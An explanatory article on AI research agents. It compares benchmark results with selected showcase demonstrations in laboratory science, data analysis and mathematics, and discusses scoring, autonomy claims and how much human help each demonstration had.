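# Systematic benchmarks and showcase demonstrations of AI research agents

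## Research agents and the two kinds of evidence about them

A research agent is a language model that plans and carries out research steps with software tools, choosing each action itself. People judge these agents by individual successes that their builders choose to publish, such as a new proof or a drug candidate, and by benchmarks, which give every agent the same tasks and count failures too. In the autumn of 2026, these two kinds of evidence seemed hard to reconcile. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by the company's agents that settled a question about the equations of fluid flow after roughly 90 years. A month later, Wu, Tu and colleagues' *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested ten agents on replicating experiments from 93 published papers, and the best agent fully completed 13 of the 93, about 14%.

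GPT-6 Astra achieved the best replication score, while OpenAI produced the other result with an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable. The two results also differ in who chose the problem, how many tries counted and how much people helped.

### How a research agent works

Suppose a biologist gives an agent a folder of measurements and asks whether a drug slows the growth of a cell line. The agent reads the file descriptions, plans a comparison of treated and untreated cells, writes a short program and runs it. The resulting plot shows one batch growing ten times faster than the rest. The agent opens the raw file, finds that that batch uses different units, corrects the program and runs it again. It stops when its checks pass or its budget runs out.

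The agent looked at the units without being told to, and this is what makes it an agent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) requires that the system, not a human, select the next action within at least one stage of research. This definition excludes a chat in which a person directs every step.

Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, runs a similar loop without laboratory data. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how one component drafts a proof, another looks for errors and a third revises the draft, until the checker approves it or the attempts reach a preset limit. The developers made checking a separate step because they had noticed that the model could then recognize flaws it had missed while writing.

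The model supplies the knowledge and makes the decisions, but on its own it only produces text. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions, running the programs it writes and feeding back the output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that any score for "an agent" measures the model and the scaffold working together. In *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 18% of the data-analysis tasks when it wrote each program in a single pass, 22% in an elaborate scaffold with a web browser and a command line, and 32% in a simple scaffold that ran the program and let the model fix its errors. The simple scaffold also cost about one seventeenth as much as the elaborate one.

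Later evidence on scaffolds appears to conflict. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each model in two scaffolds, and found that the choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. But one model used twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per solved task in one scaffold as in another. By contrast, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a small set of programming tasks fell from 68% to 34% when only the scaffold changed.

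These findings are probably compatible. The 34-point drop is between a scaffold made for software repair and a generalist one, whereas all three scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* suit programming. A poorly matched scaffold can apparently halve a model's score, while the choice among competent scaffolds usually matters much less. Two of the three comparisons cover only programming, so it is less certain how far this applies to scientific work.

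### Demonstrations and benchmarks

A demonstration is a published success for which the authors chose the problem, the system and the result to report. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and every attempt counts toward the score.

Builders of research agents often choose the problem for a demonstration after seeing where their agent makes progress. Several of the papers that Aletheia contributed to began this way. Feng and colleagues tried the agent on a wider collection of research problems, most of which yielded nothing, and followed up the unexpectedly good results. Benchmark authors fix their list of problems before any agent runs, and they tend to pick problems with known answers because they need something to grade against. For example, *PaperBench* has agents rebuild machine-learning papers from scratch, and *NatureBench* (2026) notes that most such tests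 target the understanding, reproduction or rediscovery of known findings. Tests of this kind cannot show that an agent found something new, as a demonstration can.

Demonstrations often leave out how many problems and attempts lie behind the reported success. Feng and colleagues remark that mostly successes reach the public, so they counted every outcome in one large trial. They ran Aletheia, using a model from November 2025, on 700 problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. It returned 212 candidate solutions, of which mathematicians could firmly grade 200. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nine of the 13 problems turned out to have solutions in the literature already. On the other four, the agent had found something new, though it solved two of them only in part. In a demonstration, these four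 results could fairly be presented without the total, whereas a benchmark score would be four out of 700.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If an agent solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, it solves the problem at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1%, 300 tries bring that to about 95%. Evaluators call this measure pass@k. A stricter measure is the probability that all *k* tries succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds three times out of four gets through three tries in a row only 42% of the time. Pass@k is the relevant measure for somebody who wants one proof, and the stricter measure is the relevant one for a laboratory that wants to hand over its routine analysis.

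Each attempt by a research agent costs money, and benchmarks limit how long an attempt can run. *PAPERBENCHX* allowed a median of seven hours per task. OpenAI's executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes result in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

A demonstration can still be better evidence than a benchmark in some respects. A computer checked every step of the Navier–Stokes proof, which is more reliable than the way most benchmarks grade any of their tasks. The success is therefore certain, but it doesn't show how often the same agents would succeed on other problems. Benchmark rules also normally forbid human help once an agent has started, whereas readers of a demonstration depend on the researchers to disclose what people did. Feng and colleagues propose that each paper include a short card listing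 who asked what and what the agent replied.

### Scoring an attempt

An invented task is enough to introduce the vocabulary of scoring. An agent receives a paper on a soil bacterium, along with growth measurements from 60 cultures, and must redo the analysis behind the paper's main claim, that the bacterium grows fastest at 31 °C. The task's author writes a rubric, a list of separate conditions against which graders mark the work. This one has four:

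| Condition | Weight |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the six cultures that the paper discards as failed | 20% |
| Fits the growth curve that the paper describes | 30% |
| Reports an average rate, with its uncertainty, for each temperature | 20% |
| Finds a peak within one degree of the published one | 30% |

Suppose the agent misses the footnote about the failed cultures. Its program runs, it fits the right curve and reports its averages, but the peak comes out at 27 °C. Partial credit is the share of the conditions that the work meets, here 30% + 20% = 50%. Full completion counts a task only if the work meets every condition, so here it is zero. An agent that made one such slip on each of a hundred tasks would average 50% partial credit with a full completion rate of 0%. In practice the rule for full completion can be a little looser. *PAPERBENCHX*, for example, accepts any score above 90%.

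A few lines of code can check the temperature. The choice of curve is harder to check because an agent can write the same analysis in many ways, so benchmark authors often check such conditions with a model judge, a language model that grades the work of agents. According to Anthropic, code is cheap and repeatable but rejects valid answers that come in an unexpected form. Model judges can handle open-ended work, but their marks can vary from run to run and need calibration against human experts, who are slow and expensive.

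The 50% also means little without an expert baseline, which is the score of qualified people on the same tasks, reported with the time and tools they had. The agent is far behind if microbiologists average 95% with a full day and their usual software, but it does about as well as they do if they have one hour and most of them also miss the footnote.

Benchmark scores can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill. Leakage is a flaw that lets an agent find the answers in the data or files it receives. For example, the data folder might still contain the paper's results table, which the agent can simply copy. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, in which case the model may recite the analysis instead of working it out. Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and budget to bring out a model's best performance,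 and too little of it can make scores too low. A single line reminding the agent to read footnotes might raise its score from 50% to 100%. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them.

### Three meanings of "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" covers at least three different claims about research agents, and announcements do not always specify which one they make.

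The most modest claim of autonomy is that an agent can carry out an individual step without human involvement. For example, it decides to open a raw file and opens it without asking. Every research agent is autonomous in this sense by definition.

A larger claim is that no human takes part at any point in the run, from the first prompt to the final output. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found at least one disclosed point of human involvement in 21 of them. That count somewhat overstates how much humans steer the runs, because for some systems the only such point is the choice of a topic before the run begins. The Navier–Stokes effort had long stretches without people, but it was not free of human involvement, because OpenAI's staff moved agents over from other problems once this one looked promising and used a separate tool to pass useful ideas between groups of agents. Quanta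 Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

The largest claim is that no human chooses the question or accepts the result. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the developers of an open language model rated the autonomy of AI in their own work. They defined a fully autonomous system as one that identifies its own objectives, rather than working independently toward objectives that humans set, and rated none of their tasks as fully autonomous. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI, a person still steers and audits the work at the highest level of AI involvement. Feng and colleagues call one of their papers "essentially autonomous". Aletheia produced all of its mathematics, but humans posed the questions, wrote the final text and are responsible for its contents.

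Accepting results may be the harder part. Nine of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined feed their own results into the next step, but an outside check, a physical measurement, determined what to try next in only one of them, and that system predates language-model agents. Their autonomy ratings are rough. A second rater, who saw only the abstracts of ten papers, agreed with the first half the time.

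### From single tasks to whole projects

In 2024, Chen and colleagues responded to confusion between these claims by asking for careful tests on individual tasks before anyone claimed that an agent could automate research from start to finish. The developers of an agent called The AI Scientist had just claimed that it automated the entire workflow, from the idea to the finished paper. Chen and colleagues reasoned that such an agent must be able to do each essential task in the workflow, such as processing the data, building a model and plotting the result. They also thought that separate tests reveal more about an agent's strengths and weaknesses than a verdict on a finished paper, particularly when the reviewer is a language model. The best agent in their main comparison solved about a third of the tasks.

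Although failure on parts of a research project counts against the claim that an agent can do the whole project, success on the parts does not establish that claim. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot fix its mistakes will finish a project of ten independent steps about 35% of the time. Agents that notice and fix their errors should do better, but only a test of the whole project can show how much better.

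In 2024, agents commonly scored a third or less on benchmarks, which suggested that they were generally far below experts. They now remain far below experts only on some kinds of task. The best models exceed 90% on 13 of the 54 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues studied, including GPQA-Diamond, a once-difficult set of graduate-level science questions. According to Anthropic, models went from 40% to more than 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software.

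Shi and colleagues also assembled 82 hard tasks on which no agent passed 30%. They kept only tasks that three leading models had mostly failed, which partly explains the low scores, and they did not test the strongest models of late 2026. About a third of the hardest candidates turned out to be broken rather than difficult, which suggests that faulty tests caused some earlier failures. The replication result is better evidence of a remaining gap. *PAPERBENCHX* includes GPT-6 Astra, and a working solution to every task was run first. The best agent earned 59% in partial credit but 14% in full completion, so it struggled less with the separate pieces of the work than with getting nearly all of them right in the same attempt.

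## Demonstrations that ended in a laboratory experiment

When an agent proposes a new drug or compound, there is no published answer to grade it against, as there is in most benchmarks, so somebody has to run an experiment. A convincing proposal can still fail when tested, so a successful experiment is stronger evidence than a good argument. But it doesn't show that the finding is new or how much the people in the laboratory contributed.

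Both questions came up in four demonstrations between 2023 and 2026, which divided the work between software and people in different ways:

| System | Claim when announced | Who chose what to test | Who ran the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab (2023) | Made 41 new inorganic compounds | Researchers chose the compounds, software the recipes | Robots |
| AI co-scientist (2025) | Proposed leukemia drugs and an explanation of how some superbugs arise | Software made proposals, specialists selected from them | People |
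| Robin (2025) | Found a candidate drug for a form of blindness | Software | People |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) | Cut the cost of making a protein by 40% | Software, within limits that staff set | Robots, with staff preparing the materials |

### A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic materials from powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) initially reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets after 17 days of operation. A-Lab combines several specialized models and is not a language-model agent in the usual sense, but it uses the results of earlier experiments to choose the next one.

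The team chose its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures, keeping only compounds predicted to be stable or nearly stable. For each target, one model suggested recipes by analogy with published ones and another suggested a temperature. Robots made the samples and X-rayed them, and further models estimated from the X-ray pattern how much of the target each sample contained. If the estimate was less than half, an algorithm used the reactions observed so far to propose another recipe.

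The paper reports A-Lab's failures in detail. The corrected version, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports that A-Lab made 36 of 57 compounds and that about 30% of the 353 recipes it tried produced their target. Thirty of the 36 came from recipes modeled on the literature, so most of the success came from imitating known chemistry rather than from learning during the run. Seventeen targets never formed during the run, although the database listed 16 of them as stable. The researchers later obtained two of the 17 by reworking the samples by hand.

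Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds were new, Chemistry World (2024) reported. Their main objection was that the database calculations assume each position in a crystal's repeating pattern belongs to a single element. In many real compounds, two elements share a position more or less at random, which is called compositional disorder. Suppose the calculations predict a compound in which iron and cobalt occupy separate positions, and chemists already know a version in which the two are mixed. If the robots make the known version, its X-ray pattern may lack only a few of the predicted lines, and software that doesn't account for mixing will report a new compound.

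Palgrave and Schoop thought something like this had happened with about two thirds of the products, and that chemists had already reported most of the others. Palgrave also said the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was at "completely novice human level". Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied that a person could certainly analyze the samples better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

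Szymanski and colleagues explain in their *Author Correction* (dated 2026 by Xu, Wang and colleagues in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, 2026) that "novel" meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of A-Lab's 40 reported successes, and the X-ray data were inconclusive for the other four. The team dropped one more compound because the training data had included it by mistake.

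The correction mostly upholds A-Lab's identification of its samples, but it counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and the critics do not. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about what counts as the predicted compound. X-ray data alone left some cases unresolved, and Xu and colleagues recommend that future campaigns add a second, independent type of measurement.

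In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) applied the stricter standard to 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or close to it. Only three formed a predicted, ordered structure and were new to the literature. A fourth, whose composition was already known, formed an ordered structure that nobody had described. Ten formed disordered structures related to the predicted one. This low success rate suggests that A-Lab's 63% would have been much lower if only ordered, previously unreported compounds had counted. It doesn't measure the performance of A-Lab's robots, because the group made its compounds by a different method.

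The same group also had difficulty establishing which compounds were new. It had screened out known compounds mainly by relying on the databases' labels. A more thorough search later found earlier reports of three of the 34, and a 1974 paper that listed the composition of another. One of the three was in a standard catalog of crystal structures, yet the Materials Project labeled it "theoretical". An automated laboratory that checks novelty only against such databases will also mistake known compounds for new ones.

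### Google's co-scientist and the clue in print

*Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, February 2025) introduced a system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. The system produces hypotheses and research proposals, and people run the experiments. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), some of the system's agents propose ideas and others criticize them. A tournament of simulated debates ranks the ideas by comparing them in pairs, and another agent combines and refines the leading ones.

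The result that drew the most attention concerned superbugs, bacteria that resist antibiotics. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out in the laboratory how some of them arise, but had not published the answer. They gave the AI this question because new answers could have taken years to validate, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Two days later the system returned a few hypotheses. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reports that the top one matched the team's own answer, that the superbugs can take tails from different viruses and so spread between species.

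The test was fair in one respect, because experiments had already established the right answer and the system could have missed it. But an important clue was in print. A reader's comment on Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025) quotes New Scientist as reporting that the team had published a related paper in 2023 and that the system had received it. The paper described how a family of mobile genetic elements takes tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers believed that the elements could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the elements also pick up loose tails outside cells. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said.

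The objection weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it. The system may have succeeded because it was not limited by the assumption that had held the researchers back, and a system that can help in this way is useful. However, people had chosen the question and supplied the most relevant paper, which is a large part of the work in such a problem. A single question also cannot show how often the top hypothesis would be right.

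For acute myeloid leukemia, a cancer of the white blood cells, the system proposed new uses for existing drugs and combinations of drugs before anyone knew whether they would work. Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026) states that oncologists reviewed the proposals and selected some for testing. The drugs showed promise against cancer cells in the laboratory, a result the developers call an initial validation. The treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the study's publication in *Nature* that May.

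Google DeepMind says the system can explore thousands of research directions. The oncologists chose which proposals to test, so the positive results depend on both the system and the specialists. If the oncologists were good at discarding weak ideas, the untested proposals would have done worse. The same difficulty applies to the system's work on liver fibrosis with Stanford University, published in December 2025. The system identified three new epigenetic targets (mechanisms that switch genes on or off) and suggested existing drugs that act on them. Google Cloud reports that experiments supported these ideas.

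### Robin's drug for failing eyesight

FutureHouse, a research organization that aims to automate science, let its system Robin make more of the decisions. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible blindness. Robin read the literature and hypothesized that a treatment might help the cells that support the retina engulf and clear away material, then proposed drugs that might have this effect.

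People tested ten of the molecules on cultured cells, and Robin's data-analysis agent found that one of them increased the clearing. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which pointed to a gene that helps move fats out of cells. It also used the first round's data to suggest a second set of drugs. Ripasudil, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma, performed best in that set. The work took two and a half months, from the first plans for Robin to a finished paper.

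FutureHouse calls this "end-to-end" discovery, although people carried out every physical experiment. It credits Robin with all of the hypotheses, experiment choices, data analyses and main-text figures. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts reached the same conclusions from the same raw data. Robin's developers designed the workflow that connects its agents, but people appear to have made a smaller share of the scientific choices than in the leukemia work, where specialists picked the proposals.

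Some readers responded that the idea was obvious in retrospect. FutureHouse replied, in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that to its knowledge nobody had proposed this class of drugs for the dry form of the disease. The team also conceded that the finding was no "move 37", a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo. Whether an idea is obvious is partly a matter of taste, and whether the drug works is more important to patients. The experiments measured how much material cells engulfed, which a drug could improve without preserving patients' sight.

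*Nature* published the Robin study in May 2026, alongside the one on Google's system. FutureHouse's update adds tests in human retinal stem cells and a second candidate, KL001. This experimental drug acts on the cells' daily rhythm and has never been used in humans. The authors note that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Both *Nature* studies used models that were more than a year old at publication, so they are poor evidence of what agents could do by late 2026. Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

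### GPT-5 and the cost of a protein

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced a result based on many more experiments. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins outside living cells, in a mixture of DNA, extracted cell contents and chemicals. GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, and robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, made them and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each produced. GPT-5 then used the measurements to design the next batch. After six rounds over six months, the cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, give the lowest previously reported cost as $698 a gram.

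The experiments supplied information that a model's judgment did not. In the first three rounds, a language model acting as a principal investigator graded GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. The best mixtures came from both high-graded and low-graded designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds that used no grading.

Besides loading the machines, staff wrote all the robots' programs. They also changed some of the ingredients' stock solutions after GPT-5 criticized the large differences between repeats of the same mixture in its notes. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper that described the $698 mixture. Performance jumped in that round, but so much had changed at once that it is impossible to tell how much GPT-5 contributed. However, GPT-5 had suggested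 several of that paper's key ingredients before it received the paper.

Based on Smith and colleagues' figures, a liter of the earlier mixture cost $1,676, while a liter of the new one cost about $1,283 and yielded 27% more protein. The lower cost per liter and the higher yield contributed roughly equally to the 40% saving. Most of the saving per liter came from using less DNA and cell extract. The standard protocol fixed both amounts, so GPT-5 did not choose them, although it did have to find mixtures that worked well with the smaller amounts.

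The comparison is also indirect, because Smith and colleagues took the $698 from the earlier paper and did not run that mixture beside their own. Differences between the two laboratories' cell extracts and handling may therefore account for some of the gap. They did use the earlier paper's unit prices, which removes one source of error. The $422 comes from follow-up tests that the paper describes as manual, done in small tubes. In the robots' plates, the same mixture yielded only about a tenth as much protein.

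Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in one passage and 36,000 on more than 580 plates in another. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. That low error rate depended on software that rejected unworkable designs beforehand. Because some designs would fail this check, the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many as were needed.

One of the best mixtures worked less well for other proteins. The team tried it on twelve proteins; a standard gel test showed six, and a different assay detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that it has demonstrated the improvement on only one protein and one cell-free system, and that the work required human oversight. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations "significant". Ginkgo Bioworks now sells the improved mixture, so other laboratories can test it.

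### From hypothesis to experiment and back

In A-Lab, Robin and the Ginkgo project, physical measurements influenced what the software tried next, which was rare among the mostly computer-based systems that Ding and colleagues examined. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and co-authors (2026) accept that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but argue that the loop from a hypothesis to an experiment and back to a revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". They are concerned that a few successful passes around the loop fall far short of a system that continuously revises its hypotheses as results accumulate.

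They argue that answers are harder to check in biology. In mathematics and program search, a computer can often test a candidate answer immediately and at almost no cost, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. A biological test is slow and expensive, and its result usually settles only part of the question. An agent in biology therefore has to learn from sparse, late and noisy feedback.

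Robin fits this description well, with ten molecules in its first round and one revised list afterward. In the Ginkgo project, by contrast, GPT-5 received tens of thousands of results because the brightness of a test protein is cheap to measure, but brightness could not show whether a mixture would make other proteins equally well. For now, laboratory feedback on that scale seems to be available mainly for narrow questions, not for broader ones such as whether a drug helps patients.

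Zitnik and co-authors propose that scientists continue to choose which experiments to pursue, while AI keeps a record linking every result to the hypothesis behind it. If laboratories published such records, readers could count the hypotheses that failed. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the *Nature* papers on Robin and Google's co-scientist both call for better access to negative and unpublished results.

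## Demonstrations in computing, data analysis and mathematics

Other people can in principle repeat research done entirely on a computer without needing a laboratory, but how much they learn from doing so depends on the kind of result. Peer reviewers form an opinion of a machine-learning paper, while experts can reanalyze a dataset to see whether they reach the same answer. A mathematical proof allows the most certain check because a computer can test every step.

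### The AI Scientist and peer review

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, does machine-learning research. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report that they submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading conference in 2025. The organizers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI but not which ones. Two of the three papers fell short of acceptance. The other received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough to be accepted, and the team then withdrew it as planned.

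The accepted paper tested a change to how a neural network is trained and found that it did not help the network handle new combinations of familiar elements. The workshop focused on negative results of this kind. It accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so about two of three typical submissions would have been accepted. Three papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but one acceptance doesn't suggest that the system had reached the level of the workshop's usual authors. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

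People also selected the papers. The system generated 25 ideas in core machine learning and 136 in applied areas, and the team chose three of them. The system then made 30 attempts at the experiments and 37 write-ups, 24 of them for the paper that succeeded. At each stage, the team discarded work that was off topic, had faulty code or contained formatting errors, but did not edit the rest. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the three papers without this filtering, along with many worse ones. However, people still did the part of a researcher's job that involves recognizing which results are worth publishing.

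In *The AI Scientist-v2*, an earlier account of the same experiment, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes peer review, not how often it could do so. They mention only about 40 ideas, not 161, so the exact denominator for the success rate is unclear.

The workshop's reviewers were not a very strict check. When the team examined the code behind the successful paper, it found an overlap of about 57% between the training data and the test data. This is a serious flaw in a study of how networks cope with new examples, because a network can do well on examples it has already seen by remembering them. According to the team's summary, the reviewers criticized the paper's motivation and its narrow range of experiments, but not this overlap.

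Peer review is also inconsistent. Yamada and colleagues cite an experiment at another leading conference where two committees independently judged the same submissions. Of the 206 papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only 99.

An independent evaluation of the system's first version was much less favorable. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked the system to find ways to reduce the energy use of recommendation software. This version needs a person to supply working code and a few initial ideas. The evaluators supplied two ideas, and the system added ten. It classified all twelve as new, although several were well known, including the two from the evaluators. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment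 was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout.

Beel and colleagues likened the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but were impressed that each one cost about $6 and took three and a half hours of human work. Their evaluation covers one dataset and a model from May 2024, so it is weak evidence about current agents. They did follow every idea to the end and count the failures, which is an advantage over the workshop experiment.

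Newer models probably write better papers. Yamada and colleagues ran the system with models released over about two years and found that the later ones wrote higher-scoring papers. The scores came from a model judge, which agrees with real conference decisions about as well as one human committee agrees with another. Those two committees often disagreed, so the judge is more useful for averages over many papers than for assessing a single paper.

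### Kosmos and its 102 statements

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, analyzes data that scientists have already collected. Several of the company's researchers also worked on Robin. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, and Kosmos runs agents for up to 12 hours, some analyzing the data and others searching the literature. The agents share a structured record of their findings, which Kosmos uses to choose the next tasks. In an average run, the agents execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports cites either a paper or the code that produced it, so readers can check each one.

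Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had experts do this for 102 statements from three reports that the team describes as representative. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited. They marked a statement as supported if their own analysis or literature search agreed with it, and as refuted if it did not. When an expert was unsure because of unclear wording, the team clarified the statement and asked for a definite answer. Overall, 79.4% of the statements held up, but the results varied by type:

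| Type of statement | Supported | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The low accuracy of interpretations matters most because interpretations turn a set of results into a discovery. This figure is also the least certain, since it is based on only 19 statements and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think the errors arise because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also say that a typical discovery in a report is based on 25 claims. If four out of five are right, about five will be wrong, and a scientist has to find out whether the conclusion depends on any of them.

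The team presents seven discoveries, of which three reproduce findings that Kosmos had not accessed. One of these used data from mice whose brains were protected from injury by cooling. The researchers who collected the data had concluded that the main change was in how cells recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and Kosmos reached the same conclusion. Its estimates of the individual changes were also almost identical to theirs. Both sets of estimates were calculated from the same measurements, so Kosmos's choice of the same explanation is better evidence of its judgment than the matching estimates. However, Kosmos also tried to rule out a rival explanation, which the team says this kind of data cannot do conclusively.

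The most ambitious new finding concerns nerve cells in a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease attacks early. Kosmos found that, as mice age, these cells reduce the activity of genes for enzymes that keep a particular fat on the inside of the cell membrane. When this fat is on the outside, it signals immune cells to remove the cell, which might explain why these nerve cells are vulnerable. The team found the same trend, though weaker, in another group's mouse data, and a similar one in data from human patients. These checks support the pattern in gene activity, but only a physical experiment could show that it causes the cells' loss.

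People shaped these results before and after the runs. Preliminary runs for three of the discoveries went in different directions depending on how scientists had prepared the data. For another discovery, team members wrote new titles and summaries based on an early report, and Kosmos used them to generate the final report. Repeated runs do not always make the same discoveries, so seven good examples cannot show what a user should expect from a single run.

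Collaborating scientists estimated that a 20-cycle Kosmos run did work that would have taken them about six months. Mitchener and colleagues calculated about four months from the number of papers and analyses. Both figures measure how much work Kosmos does, not how much time it saves. The team acknowledges that experts need a lot of time to find the valuable discoveries in its output and that no automated method can do this reliably.

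### A CRISPR-like pattern in DNA databases

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) presented an early result from the company's new biology group. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an odd repeating sequence in the DNA of certain bacteria. The group wanted to know whether agents could find more such oddities systematically. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a set of enzymes, accompanied by similar repeats, in the genetic code of viruses.

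Anyone with access to the databases can confirm that the pattern exists, but the enzymes' function was still unknown when Anthropic announced the result. The system could become an important tool, as CRISPR did, or prove to be of only minor interest.

Anthropic stated that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed how independently Claude had worked. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the Copenhagen team had been sharing its unpublished research with Claude, and the new finding matched that research. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery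 is sparking controversy*, reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

If the two groups worked independently, their agreement makes the finding more credible, but it also means Claude was not the first to make it. Anthropic's reply addresses whether the Copenhagen work leaked into the search, but not Mestre's main suspicion. "High-level direction" could mean asking the agents to look for anything unusual, or telling them which kinds of enzymes and repeats to look for. If the scientists gave the more specific instructions, they made much of the discovery themselves. Only a record of the instructions could show which they gave, because the DNA sequence is the same either way.

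### Navier–Stokes, Riemann and the proof checker

Mathematics largely removes the doubt about whether a result is correct. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to produce OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about a century of agent time if all of them ran the whole time. The agents showed that speeds in the equations of fluid flow can become infinite, or "blow up", even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth.

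Two months later, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read, but mathematicians confirmed it within a day.

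They could do so because Alpöge released it in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A proof in Lean begins with a formal statement of the theorem, and each step must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results by a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel tests every step and rejects the proof if any is invalid. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean reports it.

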